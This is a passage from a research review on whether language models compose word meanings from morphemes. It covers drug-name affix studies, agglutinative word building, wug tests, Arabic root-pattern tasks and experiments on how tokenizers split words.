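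| Split | Canonicity | Likeliest next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| sh + own | 0.96 | in, on, below |
| show + n | 0.29 | ights, roll, eth |
| med + ian | 0.92 | et, income, of |
| media + n | 0.26 | ation, in, ama |

When "shown" is split into "show" plus "n", as a linguist would divide it, the model continues as if "n" were the start of a new word, such as "nights". The meaningless split "sh" plus "own" works almost perfectly. Similarly, "ad" plus "vanced" works much better than "advance" plus "d". The researchers chose these extreme cases for their large differences, and a single letter is an unusually ambiguous last token. Still, a mechanism that relied on stems and suffixes should handle "show" plus "n" better than this.

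Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with "eat" plus "ing" used real morphemes, but it defined success as matching the stored embedding of "eating". A model could do this by recognizing the spelling, without using the meaning of either part. Applying Andreas's measure to the hidden states of split words, with addition as the way to combine the parts, would be more informative. If each stem and suffix contributes consistently, addition should fit derived words much better than it fit the athletes' names.

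### Words that always arrive in pieces

Canonicity requires a single-token version of the word for comparison, so Busigin and Pinter could study only words that have their own token, which are mostly common words. This excludes rare words, technical terms, many names, and most of the long derived words for which composition would be most useful. Busigin and Pinter say it remains an open question whether the same mechanism handles these words. A process that leads from "po" and "or" to the stored embedding for "poor" might not work for "musketless", which has no stored embedding.

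Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, offers some evidence about words that always arrive in pieces. The experiment used 6,607 pairs of words that people had rated for how related they are, and measured how well the similarity of the models' vectors predicted the ratings. These are the rank correlations:

| Words and vectors | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
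| Single-token words, embeddings | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Split words, embeddings | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Split words, hidden state at the last piece (layers 5–6) | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The embeddings of the pieces contain very little information about what the whole word means, but within a few layers the last piece's vector is nearly as informative as the embedding of a single-token word. The order of the pieces matters too. When Oskin reversed them, the new vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 with the original, which a simple sum of the pieces couldn't explain. Disabling the MLPs in layers 1 to 3 made the vectors much less distinctive, in line with the other studies.

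So detokenization seems to extend beyond words with their own token, and it produces vectors that reflect meaning. But people can rate only words they know, and those words generally appear in training text too. The model could have learned each word's meaning from its contexts and used the pieces only to identify the word.

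## Do models infer what an unknown word means from its affix?

Researchers can rule out memorized meanings by giving a model a word with an invented stem and a real affix. Anything the model correctly infers about the word must come from the affix or the surrounding text. Drug names suit this test unusually well because many of their endings have official meanings.

### Why drug names

The World Health Organization (WHO) has chosen generic names for medicines since the 1950s. Under its rules, the names of related substances share an element that shows the relationship (WHO, 2004). Names ending in "-cillin", such as "ampicillin", belong to relatives of penicillin. The rest of the name usually means nothing. *Strengthening Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance by Using International Nonproprietary Name (INN) Stems* describes a typical name as a random "fantasy" beginning plus a shared ending.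 Pharmacologists call the shared ending the "stem", but in the linguistic terms used here, "-cillin" is the affix and "ampi-" is the stem.

This is much more consistent than the use of an ordinary English suffix like "-er", but there are exceptions. In *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature*, Bryan, Aronson and colleagues (2015) checked 71 randomly chosen names against WHO's guide. The guide either omitted 28 of them or listed them as lacking the recommended element. For instance, the appetite suppressant clortermine doesn't contain "-orex", the element for its class.

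### Dimicillin

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, started from a list of 655 drug-name affixes published by the American Medical Association, which gives an example drug and a definition of the class for each. They built three matched names per affix:

| Type of name | Stem | Affix | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | Real | ampicillin |
| Fictitious | Invented | Real | dimicillin |
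| Fully invented | Invented | Invented | dimiglimto |

The invented stems don't occur in Wikipedia or the Merriam-Webster dictionary, and web searches turned up no drug with any of the fictitious names.

The ten models included three commercial ones (GPT-5 mini and two versions of Gemini Flash), Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5, and two versions of OLMo 3, whose training data is public. The other three, MedGemma, HuatuoGPT-o1 and Meditron3, had extra medical training.

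In the multiple-choice task, the model had to choose what dimicillin is from four options: the definition of the "-cillin" class, two definitions of unrelated drugs, and the correct answer, "non-existent drug". In the open-ended task, the model had to answer whether dimicillin is effective for a condition that the real drug treats. Another language model classified whether the answer treated dimicillin as a real medicine. Its classifications matched those of human annotators in 92% of 300 cases.

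In both tasks, models were more likely to accept fictitious names than fully invented ones. In the multiple-choice task, the effect was stronger in larger models. HuatuoGPT and Meditron3 often treated all three kinds of name as real medicines in the open-ended task. Models even tended to accept names like "tablecillin", which starts with an everyday word. Prompting them to reason before answering made them more cautious about fictitious drugs, but also slightly more likely to reject real ones.

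The multiple-choice task is the better test of meaning. The open-ended question names the condition, so a model could take dimicillin for an antibiotic because the question mentions an infection. The score also measures only whether the model accepted the drug, not whether it identified the right class. The multiple-choice options could give a different clue if the definition for "-cillin" contains a similar word such as "penicillin".

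The effect also varied between affixes. Mo and colleagues attached each affix to ten invented stems and called an affix stable if the model's preference for the right class, minus one standard deviation, was still above a threshold. They report in the main text that few affixes were stable, but in an appendix they describe stable generalization as widespread in OLMo. Their other multiple-choice results fit the main text better. Averaged over all the fictitious names, OLMo ranked the affix's class first in about 33% of trials and Qwen in about 41%, compared with 50% and 65% for real names.

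The most reliable affixes included several for cancer drugs that block one particular protein, and these endings predict the drug's action very precisely. The variety of stems an affix appears with may also matter. *Morphology in children's books, and what it means for learning* argues that people can learn an affix's meaning without instruction only if they meet it with many different stems. Comparing affixes shared by many drug names with those shared by few would show whether this is also true of models.

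### Affix, stem or whole name?

A model that answers correctly about ampicillin may have learned about the drug itself or may only be using the affix "-cillin". To distinguish these possibilities, Mo and colleagues combined real and invented stems with real and invented affixes, making four versions of each name. P is the probability the model assigns to the right definition or, in the open-ended task, to "Yes".

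total = P(real name) − P(neither part real)

affix score = [P(only affix real) − P(neither)] ÷ total

stem score = [P(only stem real) − P(neither)] ÷ total

holistic score = [P(real name) − P(only affix real) − P(only stem real) + P(neither)] ÷ total

The holistic score measures what the two real parts add when they occur together, beyond what each adds separately. This example uses invented probabilities:

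| Name | Real parts | Probability of the right definition |
|---|---|---|
| ampicillin | Both | 0.9 |
| dimicillin | Affix | 0.7 |
| ampiglimto | Stem | 0.2 |
| dimiglimto | Neither | 0.1 |

The total is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The affix score is (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, and the stem score is (0.2 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.125. The holistic score is (0.9 − 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.125. Most of the model's apparent knowledge of ampicillin therefore comes from the word's ending.

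The three scores always add up to 1, but they aren't percentages, because one can exceed 1 if another is negative. Suppose the four probabilities are 0.4, 0.8, 0.15 and 0.1, in the same order. The affix score is then 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33, the stem score is 0.17 and the holistic score is −1.5. The affix score exceeds 1 when the affix has a stronger effect with an invented stem than in the real name. OLMo's scores for the real drug antazoline were similar, with an affix score of 2.27 and a holistic score of −1.52.

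A small total also inflates the scores, since it is the number they are divided by. Mo and colleagues therefore averaged over ten sets of invented parts and set aside drugs whose total was not reliably above 0.1, which they labelled "no signal". They assigned each remaining drug to its highest score, or to a mixed group if the top two scores were within 0.1 of each other. These are the results for 653 drugs (they excluded two with irregular names):

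| Model and task | Affix | Holistic | Stem | Mixed | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 11 | 23 | 384 |
| OLMo, open-ended | 80 | 172 | 34 | 33 | 334 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 9 | 31 | 250 |
| Qwen, open-ended | 110 | 187 | 60 | 38 | 258 |
| Meditron3, multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 9 | 46 | 242 |
| Meditron3, open-ended | 39 | 97 | 23 | 20 | 474 |

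The affix dominated for 18–32% of drugs in the multiple-choice task and 6–17% in the open-ended one. This difference makes sense because an ending is often enough to choose a drug's class, while a question about a particular condition may require knowing the drug itself.

"No signal" was the largest group in every case. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary by the institute that develops OLMo, concludes that the model has less knowledge of drugs than its answers suggest. But a "no signal" label doesn't always mean that a model lacks knowledge of the real drug. Meditron3 has 474 "no signal" drugs in the open-ended task largely because it accepted almost any name, real or not.

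OLMo's training data is public, so the occurrences of each drug's name in it can be counted. In the multiple-choice task, affix scores tended to be higher for rarer drugs (a rank correlation with frequency of −0.21), and holistic scores tended to be higher for more common ones (0.17). In the open-ended task, the correlation with frequency was close to zero for the affix score and 0.19 for the holistic score. These correlations are all weak, but they fit a model that stores common names and relies more on the affix for rare ones. Dependence on the affix was not significantly related to how closely the tokens matched the boundary between stem and affix.

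### What the models say about their answers

Mo and colleagues also asked three models to explain their multiple-choice answers. For each model they used 70 real drugs with dominant affix scores and 70 fictitious drugs with the same affixes.

| Model | Chose the affix's class, real drugs | Mentioned the affix | Chose the affix's class, fictitious drugs | Mentioned the affix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
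| OLMo | 56 | 3 | 26 | 12 |
| Qwen | 51 | 3 | 41 | 8 |
| Meditron3 | 65 | 1 | 42 | 2 |

With real drugs, the models' explanations almost never mentioned the affix, even though the scores suggest that their answers depended on it. With fictitious drugs, the affix was the only informative part of the name, yet Qwen and Meditron3 still seldom mentioned it. OLMo mentioned it in nearly half of the cases where it chose the class. So the models' explanations are a poor guide to whether they used a word's parts.

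The models' errors are more revealing. OLMo described antazoline as a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is how naphazoline works. It placed seliciclib in roughly the right family of cancer drugs, but credited it with trials and results that belong to other drugs in "-ciclib". When models accepted a fictitious drug, 79% of a sample of 70 answers contained claims that were true of some real drug. Often the model treated the invented name as another name for that drug. These errors look less like applying a general meaning of "-ciclib" than like copying facts from similar names. (Telling a rule from analogy requires tests designed for that purpose.)

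### From the end of the name to the answer

Mo and colleagues used activation patching to find where the affix has its effect. They ran the model on a question about a name like "dimiglimto" and replaced one hidden state with the hidden state from the same position and layer in a run on "dimicillin". They did this for 168 sets of names, covering 56 affixes. In each set, the names' tokens lined up and the model clearly distinguished the real name from the fully invented one.

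In both OLMo and Qwen, the patch had large effects at the last token of the name, in roughly layers 2–10, and at the last token of the whole prompt, in later layers. Patching from a run with only the real stem had much weaker effects. In Meditron3, the patch raised the probability of the right definition by at most 0.18 at the end of the name (layer 4) and 0.27 at the end of the prompt (layer 25).

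The researchers infer that early layers add information about the affix to the representation of the name, and later layers carry it to the position where the model produces its answer. The first step happens in much the same place as detokenization. But these affixes come at the end of the name, so the last token often contains part of the affix. Patching that token in the earliest layers is then much like typing a different ending. Drug classes with a shared beginning, such as artemether and arterolane, would make a useful comparison because the information would have to travel to the last token.

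Another experiment used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in a model's activations to have a chosen effect. Each training pair consisted of two fictitious names with the same affix, one that OLMo had assigned to the affix's class and one that it had called non-existent. At layer 8, the strongest shift along the trained direction changed the answer to "non-existent" for 84% of the held-out names that OLMo had accepted. The opposite shift changed the answer to the class definition for 76% of the names it had rejected. Shifts along random directions had almost no effect.

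This is fairly good evidence that the direction controls the model's answer, but probably not that it encodes what "-cillin" means. Both names in each pair had the same affix, so nothing in the search favored a direction that separates penicillins from other drugs. The direction it found seems to represent something closer to whether the model relies on the affix.

### Composition or shortcut?

Mo and colleagues call the use of affixes a shortcut, because a model can sound knowledgeable about a drug when it has only recognized the class. Ai2 points out that this isn't necessarily a problem, since the endings carry information, but it becomes one when a model relies on the class instead of knowledge of the drug itself. It is sensible for a model to guess that dimicillin would be an antibiotic, but not to describe its clinical effects.

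The model can't have stored "dimicillin", so it must have learned something about "-cillin" that it can apply to a new stem. This meets only half of what composition requires, because the stem must also contribute meaning and "dimi-" has none. Even in real drug names, the first part is usually random.

*The Role of Morphological Information in Processing Pseudo-words in Italian L2 Learners* recounts how an Italian schoolchild used the word "petaloso" in an essay. The word combines "petalo" (petal) with "-oso" (roughly "full of"), so Italian speakers can work out that it means "many-petaled". If they knew only the suffix, they could tell that the word means having a lot of something, but not what that something is.

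The multiple-choice task also couldn't have detected a contribution from the stem, because only one option matched the affix. A better version would offer four meanings for a new word such as "musketless":

| | Right affix meaning | Wrong affix meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Right stem meaning | without muskets | full of muskets |
| Wrong stem meaning | without butter | full of butter |

A model that understood only "-less" would have to guess between the two meanings in the first column. For a model that understood both parts, the four probabilities would ideally be 1 for the real word, 0.5 with only the affix, 0.5 with only the stem and 0.25 with neither. The total would be 0.75, and the affix, stem and holistic scores would each be one third.

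A holistic score above zero can come from combining two meaningful parts as well as from a stored word. For drugs, Mo and colleagues have good reason to interpret the score as knowledge of the particular name, since the stems are mostly meaningless and the score rises with frequency. That interpretation would be wrong for "musketless", because both of its parts have meaning.

### Other tests of meaning

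Marelli and Amenta (2023), in *HOW TO DEAL WITH THE UNKNOWN*, did test ChatGPT on new words whose stems and affixes both had meanings. Its definitions were largely sensible, which suggests that it used both parts. But when it had to predict how meaningful people would find each word, its answers depended mostly on the affix and not on how well the two parts fitted together. A much simpler, older model predicted people's judgments better. Defining new words well and judging which combinations are natural may therefore be different skills, at least in a model from 2023.

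Recently coined words offer another test, since a model can't have memorized a word that appeared after its training data ends. *KoAGE* (2026) tested models on new Korean words. Adding an example of the word in use raised accuracy by 13 percentage points for institutional terms and by 20–21 points for the other two groups. Two-thirds of the institutional terms are sequences of nouns whose parts supply the meaning. Colloquial words were the hardest, and half of them are blends and abbreviations, which leave out pieces of their parts. Models thus seem to need context less when the parts are intact, although the groups may differ in other ways.

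Models do worse when a new word has no clear parts. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, gave five models two Italian tests that 120 people had already taken, 60 in each. In one, participants and models chose which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real word, such as "enfi" or "mavinchi" for "alcolismo" (alcoholism). In the other, they saw an invented word first and chose between two real words.

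With two invented options, the models' choices matched individual people's choices in 48.5–58.8% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Only one result was reliably above chance, from Minerva, the only model trained mainly on Italian and English from the start rather than adapted from an English-centred model. FastText, a much older program that adds up vectors for all the overlapping letter sequences in a word, reached 66.3%. Because people often disagreed with one another, always choosing the majority answer would have scored only about 70%. With two real options, the best language model reached 59.7% and fastText 58.1%.

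The comparison favours fastText, because the researchers had used its vectors to decide which options counted as related. The models are also fairly old (they include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1). Most of the invented words were not built from a stem and a suffix, so the test measures sensitivity to loose associations between spelling and meaning more than inference from affixes. Chen and colleagues suggest that tokens may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", a real Italian diminutive, but cuts "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which offers an obvious clue to a meaning.

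### How people learn from affixes

People also use affixes to understand new words, though experiments with them usually involve some learning first. *The role of morphology in novel word learning* (Solaja and Crepaldi, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which adults learned words like "crabafe", a building in a zoo where visitors can see exotic crabs, without being told that "-afe" referred to a place. A week later, they read the new word "sailafe" aloud faster after a sentence that suggested a place. They had learned the suffix's meaning and could apply it to another stem, although reading speed doesn't show whether they combined it with the meaning of "sail".

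Solaja and Crepaldi's own experiment is closer to the drug study because it attached real suffixes to invented stems. Eighty-five Italian speakers read 18 new words, each in ten sentences. One word, "cribotista", meant someone who builds underground shelters and ended in "-ista", the Italian equivalent of "-ist". Other words had endings that were not suffixes. The participants later recognized 88% of the words with suffixes and about 80% of the others.

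The participants then chose a definition for the stem alone. They were right 74% of the time if they had learned it with a suffix and 76% if with a meaningless ending. So the suffix helped them remember the word but did not help them work out what the stem meant. They seem to have assumed that similar strings have similar meanings, with or without a recognizable affix. Solaja and Crepaldi note that seeing so many suffixed words may have encouraged people to divide the other words too. Still, inferring meaning from part of a word doesn't necessarily involve a rule-based analysis of its structure, in people or in models.

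Kole and Johnson (2025), in *Transfer in Learning New Vocabulary*, tested the stem's contribution more directly. Forty-four students learned 20 English words, including "ambler" and "noctambulant", that were built on five roots. They then took a multiple-choice test on the roots and on new words such as "ambulate". Students who knew the roots did better on the new words, and root knowledge alone accounted for 42% of the variation in their scores on those words. Memory for the studied words did not significantly predict those scores. This is modest evidence that people use a general meaning for the root rather than memories of particular words, because the test had only five new words and the design was correlational. The same comparison would be easy to run on a language model, using invented roots that it must learn from examples in the prompt.

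## Can models build and judge new word forms, and does the tokenizer matter?

Speakers use morphemes to understand new words, to build them, and to notice when somebody else has built one wrongly. This is fairly easy in English because few English words have more than three or four morphemes. Turkish and Finnish are agglutinative languages, which build long words by adding one suffix after another. For example, the Turkish word "kitaplarımızda" means "in our books" and consists of "kitap" (book), "lar" (plural), "ımız" (our) and "da" (in). So many combinations are possible that no speaker could have met them all.

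### Building and judging Turkish and Finnish words

*Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tasks for these languages. In the production task, a model receives a root and a shuffled list of suffixes and has to build the word. The number of possible orders grows from six with three suffixes to 720 with six. The Turkish suffixes already have the right vowels, so the task mainly tests whether the model can put them in order.

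In the judgment task, the model judges whether a complete word is grammatical. Most of the wrong candidates have the same suffixes as the correct word in a different order, and the researchers chose the ones spelled most like the correct word. The coherence score counts an item as correct only if the model judges every candidate correctly. Most items have five candidates. If a model judged each one correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

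Both tasks also have a version with invented roots. The prompt defines each invented root by giving a real root with the same meaning, and the invented root takes the same suffix forms as the real one. Two native speakers per language did a sample of the items for comparison. This table gives the number of percentage points by which GPT-4, the best of the models, fell behind them:

| Task | Known roots | Invented roots |
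|---|---|---|
| Turkish production | 43 | 51 |
| Finnish production | 41 | 49 |
| Turkish judgment (coherence) | 19 | 47 |
| Finnish judgment (coherence) | 9 | 25 |

When building words, the other models barely did better than a program that joins the suffixes at random. Invented roots lowered GPT-4's accuracy on this task by about 10 points, but they lowered the speakers' accuracy by only 3 points in Turkish and 1.7 in Finnish.

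GPT-4's accuracy in Turkish production also fell with each additional suffix, to nearly zero for the longest words, while the speakers showed no such decline. The Turkish test has about 150 words for each length from one to seven suffixes, so very long words are much more common in it than in ordinary text. The average gap therefore exaggerates how often GPT-4 would make mistakes in everyday Turkish.

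The errors suggest that GPT-4 relied partly on stored words. With known roots, only 31% of its wrong answers in a Turkish sample were ungrammatical, but 67% contained suffixes that were not on the list, often because the model had written some other form of the word. With invented roots, which had no familiar forms to recall, 79% of the wrong answers were ungrammatical. Much of the difficulty was in ordering the suffixes. When the researchers listed them in the correct order, so that a model only had to copy them, results improved by up to 20%.

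The judgment task is easier, partly because some wrong orders have superficial flaws. Turkish does not allow two vowels to meet where morphemes join, so a model could reject candidates that break this rule without knowing anything about the suffixes. Performance fell when Ismayilzada and colleagues removed those candidates.

These models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Qwen2.5 and Aya 23) are now old, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Newer models did very well on a related task in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026). GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash had to classify invented adjectives as ordinary or as restricted, like "asleep", which English speakers avoid putting before a noun. GPT-5.4 got 39 of 40 right and DeepSeek got all 40. Both also classified all 40 invented verbs correctly as verbs of giving or of motion, using the sentences that introduced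 them.

But classifying a word from context differs from building one from suffixes, and newer work still finds differences between models and people. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested cases where people can extend a new verb based on its form. Models succeeded only when they could give the verb a meaning similar to that of an existing verb.

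### Plurals in four languages

Models do much better when they need to add only one ending. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) ran a wug test in English, Spanish, Greek and Catalan. Forty native speakers of each language and six models completed short texts that used invented nouns, 30 per language. In one text, a "sottle" appears in a garden, another appears the next day, and the participant has to give the plural.

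The speakers' accuracy ranged from 84.8% in English to 95.7% in Spanish. GPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored 100% in Spanish, and Mistral also scored 100% in English. BERT failed almost completely in every language, as expected of a model built to fill in missing tokens rather than follow instructions. The other five models together did about as well as people overall and significantly better in English. But people also lost points for typing errors and for answers such as "computer" instead of "fomputers", so the models' lead in English doesn't show that they have a better grasp of English plurals.

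The researchers then asked why models did better in some languages than in others. They compared two explanations, the complexity of a language's grammar and the amount of training text, for which they used the number of speakers as a stand-in.

| Ranking | Order |
|---|---|
| Models' accuracy, highest first | Spanish, English, Greek, Catalan |
| Number of speakers, largest first | English, Spanish, Greek, Catalan |
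| Grammatical complexity, simplest first | English, Spanish, Catalan, Greek |

Greek has the most complex grammar of the four languages, but the models were more accurate in Greek than in Catalan, which has fewer speakers. In a statistical comparison, the number of speakers predicted accuracy better than grammatical complexity did.

This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only four languages. Pantelidou and colleagues also predict that, between languages with similar numbers of speakers, models should do better in the more complex one. Their formula has four adjustable numbers, enough to fit the averages of any four languages, so the prediction has little support. Some of the Catalan errors were spelling mistakes. The plural of the invented word "fronja" should be "fronges", but both people and models often wrote "fronjes", which has the right ending.

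The test is also a weak one for rules. The researchers made the invented nouns by changing the first consonant of a real one, as in "rospital", so copying the plural of "hospital" gives the right answer. Where analogy gave an irregular form, the scoring counted it as an error, and both people and models sometimes fell into the trap by writing "sungi" for "sungus". (Endings that compete for the same stem, such as "-ity" and "-ness", allow a sharper test.)

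High accuracy on regular plurals also doesn't guarantee that models generalize as people do. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) studied Spanish verbs such as "poner" (to put), whose stem changes in "pongo" (I put). The networks received two forms of a verb and had to supply a third. They learned the irregular pattern from real verbs, but none handled 15 invented verbs as 107 Spanish speakers did.

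### The meaning of "superbizarre"

The tokenizer is an obvious possible cause when models handle word parts badly. The claim that tokens should match morphemes can mean three things: that matching them would help models produce correct forms, work out meanings, or learn from less text. Any one of these could be true without the others, and most experiments test only one.

The best-known experiment on meaning is in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2021). BERT's tokenizer splits "superbizarre" so that the first token is "superb", which suggests the opposite of what the word means. The researchers compared the tokenizer's splits with splits at morpheme boundaries, such as "super", "-", "bizarre", using the same BERT model and vocabulary for both.

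The task was to predict something about a word's meaning from the word alone. The researchers collected derived words from Amazon reviews, scientific papers and the discussion site Reddit, and labelled them automatically according to where they occurred. A word found mostly in reviews with one or two stars, for example, counted as negative. They trained each version on 60% of the words and tested it on words it had not trained on. They also trained versions that could use only the stem or only the affixes. These are the scores on a measure that combines precision and recall, averaged over 20 runs:

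| Input | Positive or negative review | Physics or computer science | Entertainment or discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts at morpheme boundaries | 0.639 | 0.723 | 0.701 |
| BERT's usual cuts | 0.624 | 0.700 | 0.664 |
| Stem only | 0.573 | 0.697 | 0.684 |
| Affixes only | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.596 |

The task is hard even for people, who got between 71% and 78% right on samples of 100 words. Splitting words at morpheme boundaries helped in all three cases, by 1.5 to 3.7 points. For single words, the difference could be much larger. BERT's tokenizer splits "overseasoned" into "overseas" and "oned", and the model gave the correct label, negative, an average probability of 0.22. When the word was split into "over", "-" and "seasoned", the probability was 0.96.

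On the two topic tasks, the stem alone did about as well as BERT's usual way of splitting words, or better. Much of the benefit on those tasks probably came from keeping the stem in one piece, which doesn't require combining it with anything. The reviews provide better evidence of composition. "Un-" makes "amusing" negative but "biased" positive, so neither part is enough to determine the sentiment, and the version with both parts beat the stem alone by 6.6 points.

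Morpheme cuts helped with rare and moderately rare words, but BERT's usual cuts worked as well or better for words that occurred more than 500 times. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that BERT stores the meanings of frequent words, even those made up of several tokens, and has to compute the meanings of rarer words from their parts. Storage would also explain why new cuts can make results worse, since BERT learned "mobilize" as "mob", "ili", "ze" and may not recognize it when it is cut differently.

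Prefixes gained more than suffixes (2.3 points compared with 1.3). BERT's tokenizer broke up the stem in about 90% of words with a given prefix, but in only about half of those with a given suffix. However, BERT is small by today's standards, and the result may not hold for models trained on far more awkwardly split words.

### Interleaved roots and patterns

"Superbizarre" has a correct place to cut because its morphemes stand side by side. Many Arabic words instead interleave a root, usually three consonants that carry the core meaning, with a pattern that supplies the vowels and sometimes further consonants, so no cut can separate the two. Arabic grammarians write patterns with the placeholder consonants f, ʿ and l. To combine the root k-t-b, which has to do with writing, with the pattern "mafʿūl", we replace f with k, ʿ with t and l with b, which gives "maktūb", meaning "written".

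*Morphemes Without Borders* (Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a root and a pattern and asked them for the word. It used 130 combinations with real roots and 100 with invented ones. It also scored how well each model's tokens matched the morphemes in a large collection of Arabic news text, with 100 being a perfect match.

| Model | Tokens per word | Match with morphemes | Correct, real roots | Correct, invented roots |
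|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 35 | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 4.0 | 25 | 95% | 92% |
| Fanar | 1.9 | 34 | 57% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.1 | 36 | 43% | 30% |
| Cohere | 1.9 | 33 | 44% | 29% |
| ALLaM | 1.2 | 39 | 67% | 20% |
| Llama 3 | 2.2 | 33 | 26% | 10% |

GPT-4's tokens match morphemes worst, yet it built 92% of the words with invented roots. ALLaM, a model developed for Arabic, has the best match but built only 20%. It sometimes replaced the invented word with a real one, as when it was given the root n-f-gh and the pattern "fiʿāl" and answered "nāfiʿ" ("useful") instead of "nifāgh". Alakeel and colleagues conclude that tokens that match morphemes are neither necessary nor sufficient for building new words.

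Matching tokens to morphemes seems "not necessary", at least for this task. The study is weaker evidence on whether matching would help, because the models also differ in size, training data and skill at following instructions. Alakeel and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations can't establish causes. Their scores also compare tokens with morphemes that stand side by side, such as prefixes and suffixes, and not with the interleaved roots and patterns that matter most here. GPT-4's short tokens may even help in a task that involves replacing single consonants, though GPT-4o did slightly better with longer ones.

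GPT-4 looks far more capable here than it did in Turkish. The Arabic task needs one substitution, and the prompt shows where each consonant goes, while the Turkish task can involve arranging seven suffixes. Ismayilzada and colleagues tested whether tokenization caused the poor Turkish results. When they replaced the morphemes listed in the prompt with pieces from GPT-4's own tokenizer, performance hardly changed. This makes it less likely that unfamiliar pieces in the prompt caused the failure, but it can't show how GPT-4 would have done if it had learned Turkish from morpheme tokens.

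### Training the same model with different tokens

Answering that question requires training models that differ only in their tokens. Even then, a tokenizer that matches morphemes usually cuts words into more pieces, and the extra pieces could explain any difference in results. Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, separated the two effects for Amharic, a language of Ethiopia that also interleaves roots and patterns. For example, "säbbärä" (he broke) and "säbari" (breaker) both come from the root s-b-r. Each character of the Amharic script stands for a consonant and vowel together, so the two words don't share the written characters for their root.

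Antall and Saha built a tokenizer that gives every form of a root the same root token and puts the pattern in a token of its own. As a control, they trained models on a scrambled version, which cuts each word into the same number of pieces but assigns its root token at random. The task was to find names and dates in news text. This table gives the differences in a score that combines precision and recall, from two separate implementations:

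| Comparison | First implementation | Second implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled roots minus byte-pair encoding | +4.3 | −3.4 |
| Real roots minus scrambled roots | +4.9 | +4.7 |
| Real roots minus byte-pair encoding | +9.1 | +1.3 |

The benefit of real roots over scrambled ones was almost the same in both implementations, 4.9 and 4.7 points. The effect of the different cuts changed direction, and Antall and Saha could not identify why. Without the scrambled control, the first implementation would have made morpheme tokens look twice as useful as they were, and the second would have made them look nearly useless.

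The results also depended on how the model labeled a word split into several tokens. In the first implementation, averaging the vectors of all the word's tokens put the root-based tokenizers 7 to 9 points ahead of byte-pair encoding, while using only the first token's vector put them slightly behind. In two larger models pretrained on many languages, this choice changed the results by less than a point.

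Real roots probably help because what a model learns from one form of a word then carries over to its other forms, though Antall and Saha did not test this explanation. This should matter most when data are scarce, and these models were tiny, with one to two million parameters and 1,750 training sentences. A model trained on thousands of examples of every common form has less to gain.

*Preserving Morphemes* (2026) reports a smaller benefit for Nepali in language models with 17 million parameters. Splitting words at morpheme boundaries lowered prediction error, measured in bits per byte of text, by 0.9–1.6% and produced 16% more tokens per word. A program that finds recurring pieces without any knowledge of Nepali grammar improved prediction by the same amount. On practical tasks, the only lasting benefit was in recognizing names that had not occurred in training. This fits Hofmann and colleagues'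 finding that how words are split matters most for unfamiliar words.

The word pieces most useful for predicting text are not always morphemes. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026) tracked models that learn to split words into tokens while learning to predict text. Such models should settle on morphemes if those are the best units for prediction. In English, one model first split "reaping" into "rea" and "ping", and 750 training steps later into "reap" and "ing". In Tamil, an agglutinative language, a model split one word correctly early in training but incorrectly later. Overall, the match between tokens and Tamil morphemes rose and then fell.

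### Vocabulary size in Turkish

For ordinary tokenizers, the match with morphemes depends partly on the size of the vocabulary. A small vocabulary cuts words into fragments, while a large one stores many inflected words whole. Altinok (2026), in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, trained Turkish tokenizers with vocabularies of 2,000 to 128,000 entries and then trained a BERT-style model with each one. These are some of the results for tokenizers built from the largest collection of text:

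| Measure | 10,000 entries | 32,000 entries | 52,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Match with morpheme boundaries (all text collections) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Positive or negative review | 84.1% | 84.7% | 85.7% |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentence (0 = chance) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Grammatical links between words | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Altinok argues that models do best on review and grammaticality tasks when tokens match morphemes most closely, typically with vocabularies of 20,000–32,000 entries, but the scores in the table don't support this. All three task scores are slightly higher at 52,000 entries than at 32,000, where the match is closest. Name recognition followed no clear pattern, and its best vocabulary size ranged from 10,000 to 128,000 entries depending on the text used to build the tokenizer.

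Morphemes helped more in simpler networks without this pretraining. On name recognition, recurrent networks scored about 0.50 with whole words, 0.70 with single letters and 0.75 with morphemes. Whole words did badly because many Turkish word forms in the test did not appear in training.

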